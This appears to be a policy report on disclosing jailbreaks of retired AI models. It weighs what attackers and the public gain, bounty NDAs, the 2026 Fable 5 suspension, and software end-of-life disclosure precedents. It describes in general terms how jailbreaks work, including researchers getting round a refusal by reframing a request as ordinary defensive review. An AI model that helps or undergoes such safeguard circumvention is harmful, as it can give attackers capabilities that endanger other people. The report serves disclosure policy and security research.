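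The lack of a case traced to a published jailbreak is only weak evidence that publication is safe. Investigators may recover a criminal's prompts, but they rarely learn what the criminal had read, and a reworded version of a published technique may look like the attacker's own invention. The known cases do show that attackers can jailbreak models without researchers' help, which is the basis of two common arguments for publishing.

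### "It is already public"

If a working prompt already circulates widely, posting it again gives attackers very little. Under Anthropic's draft, such a prompt gets the full score for discoverability. This argument is strongest for famous prompts, which developers have probably also trained against.

A new combination of known techniques gives attackers new information, because finding the techniques is much easier than choosing ones that work together. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's combinations succeeded far more often than random ones. Publishing a working combination gives that expert judgment to readers who lack it. The argument that disclosing known techniques gives attackers nothing new therefore doesn't cover new combinations, though people often apply it to them.

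The same applies to what the model writes. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most of the information elsewhere. He told DW that AI models change the "speed, ease and comprehensiveness" of the search, and that a bomb-making coach differs from a bomb-making manual. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, doubts that AI alone will make attacks more successful, because success depends on many other things. Both could be right, since easier access to information may lead more people to attempt an attack without making each attempt more likely to succeed.

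Comparing each jailbreak with the alternatives can also understate what disclosure gives attackers. Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, can both help with the same cyberattack once jailbroken. If a different person publishes each jailbreak, both can point out that the other is available. Each disclosure then seems to add nothing, although attackers would have neither jailbreak if both people had kept quiet. It is safer to compare a jailbreak with what attackers can reliably get now than with another jailbreak that somebody might publish.

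Attackers probably gain little from a disclosed jailbreak when an open-weight model with its refusals removed does the task equally well. But the hackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, even though open ones were available. They may have wanted stronger models or more convenient tools, and a jailbreak of a closed model would be useful to them either way.

### "Attackers will find it anyway"

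Whether this is true depends on the attacker and the model. The UK AI Security Institute's expert testers once took only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but several hours for a later generation of models, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. A few hours of work will not stop a skilled attacker with a serious purpose, but it may well stop someone who is merely curious or doesn't know where to begin.

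The costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* roughly indicate how much publishing a jailbreak would save an attacker. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, so publishing one more jailbreak of either would save a skilled attacker very little. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so one that worked on either would be worth far more, even if its finder had developed it on a model that has since been retired.

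These figures leave out the attacker's time and skill, which are often the larger obstacles. Copying a published prompt can save an expert a few hours, but it may give a beginner an ability they could never have gained on their own. Publication could also lower costs for sellers of jailbroken models by giving them free jailbreaks. Services like Xanthorox depend on commercial models, so they need a new jailbreak whenever a developer blocks the old one.

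Even techniques that no longer work alone can serve as raw material for an automated search for new ones.

The argument also leaves out timing. If attackers would have found a jailbreak a year later, publishing it now gives them an extra year to use it. That matters little if developers fix the affected models within days, but much more if a developer doesn't respond to reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe one such case, in which Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

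### Prompts, techniques and outputs

What attackers gain depends heavily on which part of a jailbreak the finder releases.

| What the finder releases | What an attacker gets | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|
| A working prompt | An attack that anyone can copy | When neither it nor a close variant works on any available model |
| The class of technique | A starting point for someone who can write prompts | When developers can block most versions of it |
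| A harmful output | The information itself, with no need for a model | When the information stops being useful, which may be never |

Working prompts save attackers the most effort, especially unskilled ones, but they are also the easiest part for developers to block. The name of a technique saves much less and usually appears in earlier research. A detailed explanation is less convenient than a prompt but may remain useful for longer.

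Harmful outputs such as weapons instructions stay just as dangerous after the model is retired. Whether the finder should publish them therefore doesn't depend on whether the model has been retired or patched, or whether the jailbreak still works when retested.

Code that exploits a software flaw becomes less useful as people install the fix, though some may never install it. If a jailbroken model finds a previously unknown flaw, whoever jailbroke it should report the flaw to the software's maker, separately from the jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft, a single output of this kind can justify a higher severity level even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of a software update, so weapons instructions may stay dangerous indefinitely.

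A static document is less helpful than a live model in that the reader can't ask it questions. Former Boko Haram members described using AI to troubleshoot weapons and review failed attacks, which a page of instructions can't do. A working jailbreak of a live model may therefore be more dangerous than any single answer it produced. This is a reason to protect the prompt as well as the answer, which may still contain the one step an attacker was missing.

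The finder often can't tell whether an answer contains such a step. Jailbroken models make mistakes, and a layperson may mistake a useless recipe for a dangerous one, or the reverse. Testing the instructions could be dangerous or illegal. The finder should treat technical weapons content as accurate unless a qualified expert has found otherwise, and even then should not publish corrections. Barton-Cooper redacted guidance on making a chemical weapon from the evidence he sent SpaceXAI, even though the report was private. To support a public claim, a finder can instead publish an expert's rating of how accurate and detailed the answers were.

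## What the public gains from disclosure

Customers, regulators, journalists and other researchers can learn from a retired model's jailbreaks. They mostly want to know how well the developer handled the jailbreaks, and few need a working prompt for that.

### What outsiders could find out

| Question | What outsiders need | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Were the safety claims at launch true? | Whether a jailbreak existed, which version it affected, when the developer learned of it and how severe it was | 1 to 3 |
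| How long did a reported flaw stay open? | The dates of the report, the reply and the fix | 2 |
| Did the developer grade severity fairly? | The rating, the reasons for it and a second opinion | 3 in public, 5 to 7 for the expert who gives the second opinion |
| Does the same weakness keep coming back? | The class of technique and the later models it worked on | 2 and 4 |

Developers word their launch claims carefully, so outsiders need to know when a jailbreak was found and reported to judge whether a claim was true. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For the next version, Fable 5.1, it stated that it had not found evidence of a critical jailbreak. A statement like the second was false if the company already had a report of such a jailbreak, but true when made if somebody first found one six months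 later. To judge "extremely difficult", outsiders also need to know how long the finder took, since a jailbreak that took an afternoon counts against the claim much more than one that took three months.

How long a flaw stayed open is the easiest thing to publish, but retirement complicates it. Suppose a company received a report in January of a jailbreak in its model Alder, never blocked the technique, and retired Alder in November. The flaw was open for ten months, and it is still open if the technique also works on Alder 2. Counting retirement as a fix would hide that the company never blocked the technique and that the flaw may still be open.

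Severity is harder to check. Developers grade reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to grade low, because admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Finders who want money or attention have a reason to overstate the severity. Only someone who has read the model's answers can judge how severe the jailbreak is, but one expert can do this in confidence. The public then needs to know the expert's verdict and any ties the expert has to the company, but not the model's answers.

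To tell whether a weakness recurs, outsiders need the technique to be classified neither too broadly nor too narrowly. If the class is "role-play", almost every new jailbreak would count as a recurrence, but a very precise label may reveal how the jailbreak works. A developer could avoid this problem by giving each flaw a reference number and listing the later models that had it.

Publishing working prompts mainly helps other researchers reproduce a result, but they can't do that once a closed model is retired. The prompt alone doesn't prove that the model ever answered it. Researchers can still try it on current models, but attackers can too.

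### What the bounty programmes allow

Some finders have already agreed not to disclose jailbreaks without permission. OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The company selects the participants, who must sign an NDA. In the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under that wording, a participant needs permission even to announce that a jailbreak existed (level 1). The programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 after 27 July 2026, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the secrecy as indefinite.

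Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without "express consent", according to the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote. The ban presumably still applies after the model is retired.

Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. On 30 June 2026, it announced a programme for those that affect Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with the company, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but the lasting danger of weapons instructions is a better reason for part of the difference. That danger justifies keeping prompts and outputs secret,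 but not dates and severity ratings.

A company can support publication in its disclosure terms and still keep a veto over it. In the May 2026 terms of its ordinary software bounty, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may, and it sets itself no deadline for doing so. In the same terms, it says it fully supports their right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. This bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, which finders are supposed to email to a separate address.

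### Most AI companies have no rules for jailbreaks

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked a channel.

Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, while 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it. The numbers are small, and the newest policies date from August 2025, so the sample misses the programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI started in 2026.

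The companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and other AI flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote that some issues can't be fixed directly, and Meta said that some can't be reproduced consistently. Google's first argument doesn't account for attackers who use a jailbreak to harm other people. The other reasons explain why a company might not want to pay for every report, but not why the finder should stay silent.

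A finder who tests a model from a company with no policy hasn't signed an NDA, so in one respect they are freer than a bounty participant. But they have nobody to agree a disclosure date with, and may not be able to find out whether the company has fixed anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting and found no acknowledgement of receipt, no way to track a report and no place to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

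### How the same companies treat other people's flaws

When Anthropic and OpenAI find flaws in other companies' software, they are the ones who want to publish. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for the software's maker. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private by default and doesn't commit to a timetable, but it lists exceptions.

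| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None; usually waits for the maker's consent |
| The maker doesn't respond | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | May publish |
| The maker disputes the severity | Usually accepts the maker's view | May publish |

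Anthropic's shorter deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and until then the limit is 90 days. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the change as a response to the use of AI to find flaws. Anthropic shortened the deadlines because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. The same is probably true of jailbreaks, since AI models can now write those too.

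Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. It may wait longer if installation is unusually complicated.

Both companies allow themselves more freedom to publish flaws in other companies' software than they give participants in their own bounties. OpenAI reserves the right to publish if a software maker ignores its report or disagrees about severity, but participants in its biological bounty have no such right when OpenAI does the same. Anthropic normally publishes within weeks of a patch but forbids its bounty participants to discuss jailbreaks it has already resolved.

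A good patch removes a software flaw, but a new classifier usually blocks only a known jailbreak technique and some of its variants. However, a developer can update a model on its own servers for every user at once, so users don't need 30 days to install a fix. Anthropic's rule for flaws that affect many projects is the part of its policy that best fits a transferable jailbreak. Under that rule, Anthropic aims to tell all the affected parties, and give them what they need to respond, before the finding becomes public.

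### The Fable 5 suspension, in order

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a good test of what outsiders can learn from a disputed jailbreak, because the argument was largely public, though the main evidence stayed private.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Shortly afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have jailbroken it and posted screenshots. Anthropic denied it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company found that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It had also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce something dangerous. Only Anthropic could check the screenshots against its own records.

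The government's order followed an unpublished report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Some accounts wrongly name Pliny's separate claim as the cause. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about the report on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

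The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and provided no details of the threat. The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

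Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models for flaws this small, no developer could release a new model. On the administration's side, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware, and a source told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had taken the finding seriously.

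Anthropic then showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, using some code with known flaws and some in which they had planted flaws, and it had refused. They got their results by making an ordinary defensive request instead and then doing several steps by hand. Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to do this work and a developer can't remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

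Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop. It also quotes Senator Warner, who suspected that hostility towards Anthropic motivated the order. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

On 15 June, Fortune (2026) printed the key phrase of the technique while Fable 5 was suspended, which was much like publishing a jailbreak after the model's retirement. The model returned 16 days later, and by then Anthropic had trained a classifier against the technique. But the publication was fairly harmless mainly because other models still on sale could do the same work. If the phrase had unlocked something only the strongest models could do, the suspension would have been a poor reason to print it.

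Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It retested the tasks on weaker models and reported that models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

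### What nobody outside could check

The retest is the best evidence that the jailbreak was minor, but Anthropic ran it and published only the results, so outsiders couldn't repeat it without the code and transcripts. Moussouris's review supports the same conclusion. Although Anthropic chose her, her review deserves some weight because she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But the review was one reader's opinion of a document that others couldn't see.

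Outsiders also could not tell whether Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or had barely had time to look at it. A timeline showing when Amazon first told Anthropic, when Anthropic replied, and what it offered to do would have been enough to settle this. That is level 2 disclosure, which does not help attackers.

It was also unclear why the government had changed its mind. On the day the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which technical or policy changes had met the Commerce Department's concerns. Anthropic reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see what purpose the new classifier served other than ending the dispute.

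Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding, but didn't say how many, so outsiders couldn't measure the problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defensive work now triggered the safeguards and went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Publishing the false alarm rates from before and after the change would have shown whether she was right.

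### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Companies have good reasons to withhold some jailbreak details. Copycats can use a jailbreak as soon as it is public, and a developer may need weeks to block it and its variants. Details of an old jailbreak can also help someone attack a current product, because a safeguard may outlast the model. Opus 5.5, for example, shares biological safeguards with Fable 5.

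Another problem is that false or exaggerated claims spread quickly, and a company may be unable to rebut them without revealing what its classifiers look for. Since June 2026, developers can also argue that a government may pull a model within a day because of a finding that later turns out to be minor. This is a serious argument for verifying jailbreaks before announcing them, but a weaker one for secrecy, because in that case officials and the company were arguing over a report that almost nobody else could read.

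These reasons for secrecy apply to prompts and mechanisms for a limited time. They don't explain why a finder should never be allowed to say that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was and how long the fix took. Permanent secrecy protects slow developers as well as the public, because outsiders can't tell a developer that fixed a jailbreak in two days from one that took a year. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that, despite those contacts, developers listen but then dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't guarantee that they will act.

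Permanent NDAs may also drive away people who find jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe jailbreakers who publish on X because the alternative is permanent silence, and quote one potential applicant to OpenAI's biological bounty who thought an NDA was too much to ask. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many skilled people stay out because of NDAs. But a developer that loses them learns about fewer jailbreaks, and the ones it misses may become public without warning.

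Someone who finds a jailbreak outside these programmes can keep more freedom to publish. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems independently, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of the most serious weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. It also keeps the freedom to publish its research, partly to give developers a reason to fix problems.

### Who might be sued

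Liability gives companies a reason to stay silent that has little to do with security. A written report shows that the company knew about a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record might "help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suggest that this is one reason some developers leave reports unanswered. They also point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, before walking back its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI was concerned about liability, but it isn't evidence that any company buried a report.

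A company might want to keep a retired model's jailbreak secret even when no current model is at risk, because someone the model harmed while it was in service may still sue. However, a dated record can also help the company if it shows that the company quickly fixed the flaw.

Finders also worry about legal action, because their tests may break the developer's terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that don't. But a safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks if the policy excludes them from its scope.

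Disclose.io, which campaigns for the legal protection of security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. People who find jailbreaks may also fear blame if somebody uses a prompt they published to do harm. Both they and developers can therefore have reasons to disclose less than they safely could, and the public may never hear about jailbreaks whose existence, dates and severity would be harmless to reveal.

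A finder should check which terms they accepted when they tested the model and reported the jailbreak, and keep a copy. Under Anthropic's software bounty, for example, a report remains subject to the policy in force when the finder submitted it, even if the company later relaxes its rules. If the terms require the company's consent to publish, the finder can ask to publish only the dates, the severity and the class of technique. The company will find that harder to refuse on security grounds than a request to publish everything.

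## What software security does with unsupported products

Software vendors stop fixing old products long before everyone stops using them. If a researcher then finds a flaw, publishing it warns the remaining users but also informs attackers, and no patch will follow. People in software security have debated this problem for years and written rules for it. Those rules are the closest precedent for jailbreaks of retired models, though they fit some cases much better than others.

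### The dispute over end-of-life flaws

The CVE Program runs a public catalogue of software flaws and gives each one an identifier, such as CVE-2025-29635. Companies use scanners that raise an alert when their software appears in the catalogue, so they can easily miss a flaw that has no identifier. The program authorises other organisations to assign identifiers, and many of these organisations are the vendors themselves.

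Vendors did not always want to do this for products they had abandoned. The CVE Program's *End of Life Vulnerability Assignment Process* (2020) records their objection that they would have to assemble a team to confirm a flaw in something customers should no longer be running. Other participants replied that the flaws exist and that users should know about them, even though it is unwise to keep using the product. The program never reached full agreement, but the policy it adopted in July 2020 favours telling users.

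Under that policy, the finder first takes the flaw to the vendor with evidence that it exists, unless the vendor has announced that it doesn't assign identifiers for end-of-life products. The vendor can assign an identifier, or decline and give a reason. If it declines, the finder can appeal to an organisation that assigns identifiers as a last resort, which hears both sides and decides. The vendor has no duty to investigate or fix the flaw.

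The record of such a flaw carries the tag "unsupported when assigned", which means that the vendor had already ended support when somebody requested the identifier. Users should therefore not expect a patch. Instead of waiting for an update, as they reasonably could with a supported product, they need to upgrade, replace the product or protect it in some other way.

A record may carry the tag only if every affected version is out of support.

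The program has since strengthened the policy. In 2020, the policy was that organisations "may" assign identifiers for end-of-life flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, they "should". If a flaw is already public, the vendor has 72 hours to act before the program lets someone else assign the identifier. A vendor also loses the right to decide first if it offers no way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict publication. An AI company's bounty would break this rule if its NDA covered even the existence of a flaw and there were no other way to report it.

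In January 2025, the maintainers of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, tested the limits of the policy by issuing three CVE identifiers that covered all discontinued versions without naming any particular flaw. Gonzaga explains in *Updates on CVE for End-of-Life Versions* that the maintainers lacked the resources to check more than 20 old versions, and that people still downloaded version 16 about 11 million times a month, more than a year after support ended. The CVE Board rejected the identifiers. In May 2025, the CVE Program clarified its rules, which now forbid assigning an identifier just because a product has reached end of life.

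The maintainers now list old versions as affected by each new flaw unless they have information to the contrary. On the podcast Open Source Security, Aaron Frost and the host recommended the same presumption, "vulnerable until proven otherwise", because many organisations assume that a version missing from the list is safe. A jailbreak notice that names only the retired model could instead mislead readers about newer models, which they may assume are safe when nobody has tested them.

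The CVE policy is a weaker precedent for publishing jailbreak prompts than it may appear, because a CVE record does not have to include code that exploits the flaw. It only has to name an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it briefly and link to a public source. The program has settled that people should publish roughly what this report calls levels 1 to 4 for jailbreaks, even if no fix is coming, but not whether they should publish more.

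### Three disclosure deadlines

Organisations that report flaws to vendors have to decide how much more to publish. The table compares three of them: CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon; Project Zero, a security research team at Google; and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that acquires flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors.

| Organisation | Time the vendor gets | What it publishes if no fix is coming |
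|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | A public note, with any statement from the vendor |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a patch | The full technical report, with an assessment of the vendor's response |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | A limited advisory with ways to reduce the risk |

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publishing a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a difficult change, such as a new technical standard. It may also decide not to publish. It argues that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they must release everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

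Project Zero's *90+30 policy* rewards vendors for patching. If a vendor releases a patch within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team normally publishes that day, but it may allow 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

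If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero doesn't wait the full 90 days. It treats the report as an ordinary bug, which anyone may discuss, and publishes the technical details (Project Zero, 2019). This is rare. By the team's count, as of July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch.

The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows the longest wait and commits to the least detail. If a vendor can't or won't fix a flaw, the programme offers to work with the vendor on a public notice that includes workarounds. It promises that no flaw will be "kept quiet" because a vendor doesn't want to deal with it, and plans to publish a summary of its communication with the vendor. Jailbreak researchers could publish a similar summary of their communication with the developer, which would show the public how the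 developer behaved without helping attackers.

All three organisations hold that a vendor can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely by declining to fix it. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a finder's implied obligation to coordinate with a vendor ends once the vendor has reviewed the report and decided to do nothing. A developer that says it won't act on a jailbreak because the model is retired has arguably released the finder in the same way, unless the finder has signed an NDA. But the developer can't decide for another company whose model is also vulnerable and which has not yet had a chance to respond.

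In a trial that began in 2025, Project Zero also announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, that the flaw exists and what the deadline is. It argues that attackers gain nothing useful from this because all complex software has flaws. An attacker likewise learns almost nothing from hearing that another jailbreak exists, because the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

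### WannaCry and Windows XP

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, was only a small part of the problem in the best-documented case, although accounts of the attack often blame it.

Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017 for the Windows versions it still supported, including Windows 7, 8.1 and 10, but ordinary users of XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 did not get it. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the attack code that WannaCry later used to spread. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017), published on the day of the attack, announced the "highly unusual step" of offering the patch to all users of those three unsupported versions. It also noted that the attack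 had not targeted Windows 10.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the patch. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. In March and April, the NHS's technology body had sent urgent warnings to install the patch. Better firewall management would have protected the organisations even without the patch. These findings cover only the NHS in England, and the mix of Windows versions may have been different elsewhere.

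The case shows the danger of judging a flaw by the oldest product that has it. XP and Windows 7 shared the flaw, so publishing an exploit because XP was obsolete would have endangered many computers running Windows 7. A jailbreak that works on both a retired model and its successor poses the same problem.

Slow patching, the other cause of the damage, is much less of a problem for hosted models, because customers don't have to install anything.

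### A flaw in a retired router

Published exploit code can remain useful to attackers for a long time. In March 2025, two researchers disclosed a flaw in D-Link's DIR-823X routers and posted code to demonstrate it. D-Link had retired the routers by that September. In March 2026, the internet security company Akamai saw attackers trying to exploit the flaw to add routers to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Akamai knew of no earlier attacks using the flaw. By late April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had marked the flaw as actively exploited, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

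Much of the attack matched the researchers' code, although the code was no longer on the website where they had posted it. The attackers had probably copied it or built on it, so removing it did not prevent the attack. Akamai recorded the attacks on honeypots (decoy devices), so its evidence doesn't show how many real routers the attackers took over. The attackers also tried known flaws in two other brands of router, and might have taken over routers even without this flaw.

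The flaw became public about six months before D-Link retired the routers, according to Akamai's dates. Retirement left the owners worse off because their routers still worked but they could no longer expect a fix. Retiring a hosted model has the opposite effect because attackers lose access along with everyone else.

### What publication does to the number of attacks

The best-known measurement of how much publication matters in general comes from *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), which used download records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

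Both sides of the debate can use this result. Secrecy did not protect the first victims, whom attackers could target for about ten months before the public heard of the flaw. But far more attacks followed disclosure, presumably because many more criminals learned of the flaw. All 18 flaws were already being exploited, so they may not be typical of flaws known only to a researcher. The study also counted from the date of disclosure, whether or not anyone had published working code, so it can't separate the effect of publishing code from the effect of announcing the flaw.

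Project Zero argues that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes no real difference to attackers in the short term. This is the team's judgment rather than a measurement, and it depends on conditions that a jailbreak may not meet:

- **The published flaw is only part of an attack.** Attackers usually need to combine several software flaws and do a lot of further work. A working jailbreak prompt is often the whole attack.
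- **A patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline.** This may be true of one prompt, but developers can take much longer to block a whole class of technique.
- **Attackers risk detection once a flaw is public.** This applies to hosted models too, because the developer can watch for the published technique. It doesn't apply to someone running an open-weight model privately.

Project Zero also observes that attackers who rely on public information prefer flaws that need little extra work, or wait for a complete exploit to leak. A working jailbreak prompt attracts them because it also needs little extra work, so the team's argument supports publishing a summary of a jailbreak more than publishing the prompt.

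Some evidence suggests that disclosure deadlines make vendors work faster. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. The team chose these examples itself, and the vendors may have had other reasons to improve. A deadline for a retired model's jailbreak could similarly speed up a fix if current models share the weakness. If none do, the developer has nothing left to fix, although it may handle the next report faster if it expects the finder to publish.

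### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare software flaws with other kinds of dangerous knowledge. Publication does more harm if attackers can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. It does more good if defenders also lacked it, if publication gets more people working on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can spread easily.

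The people who gain most from publication are those skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who falls within it depends on what the researcher releases. Ready-made code helps less skilled attackers too, while a new insight mostly helps skilled ones who could not quite have found it themselves.

Software flaws usually do well on this test. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw independently, so secrecy achieves less. Flaws in other fields do less well. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which is expensive and must be done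 one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Disclosure loses most of its advantages once software reaches end of life, because no patch will come. The case for it then depends mainly on whether users can protect themselves another way, such as by upgrading or disconnecting the product. They often can, but compatibility problems or contracts may keep them on the old version.

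Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication is less likely to improve security in AI research than in software. For jailbreaks, their questions are more useful than this conclusion, which doesn't settle the matter. They wrote before chatbots were widespread and were mostly concerned with AI that exploits social habits. In one of their examples, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. Nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice, but a developer can change a model or its classifier.

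### How well the comparison fits retired models

The answers depend on whether the weakness remains in a model people can still use. The table compares unsupported software with a fully withdrawn hosted model.

| Question | Unsupported software | Retired model, weakness gone | Retired model, weakness survives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk? | People who still use it | Nobody | Anyone an attacker could harm with a current model |
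| Can the developer fix it? | It has stopped issuing fixes | There is nothing to fix | It can block the known technique and some variants |
| How quickly does a fix spread? | Not applicable | Not applicable | At once, on the developer's own servers |
| What can readers do? | Upgrade, replace or disconnect it | Study the jailbreak | Little, unless they run a product built on the model |

If the weakness is gone, the case for disclosure is stronger than it is for unsupported software. The CVE Program accepts some risk to people who still run an old product so that all of them can learn of the flaw. Once nobody can use a hosted model, disclosure can't put its users at risk, but it has little defensive value either. The remaining reasons to publish are to let others study the jailbreak and check the developer's claims. Open-weight models are much more like unsupported software, because copies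 stay in use and no fix can reach all of them.

If the weakness survives in a current model, the better comparison is a flaw that supported and unsupported products share. In October, Paganini (2026) reported on the website Security Affairs that a Wi-Fi flaw dated from 2010. The flaw is in Broadcom software that several manufacturers use to set up wireless networks, so it affects millions of routers, according to WinFuture's *Seit 16 Jahren bekannter Bug bedroht heute Millionen WLAN-Router* (2026). Someone who had found it in a discontinued router and checked only that manufacturer's newer models could have missed most of the danger.

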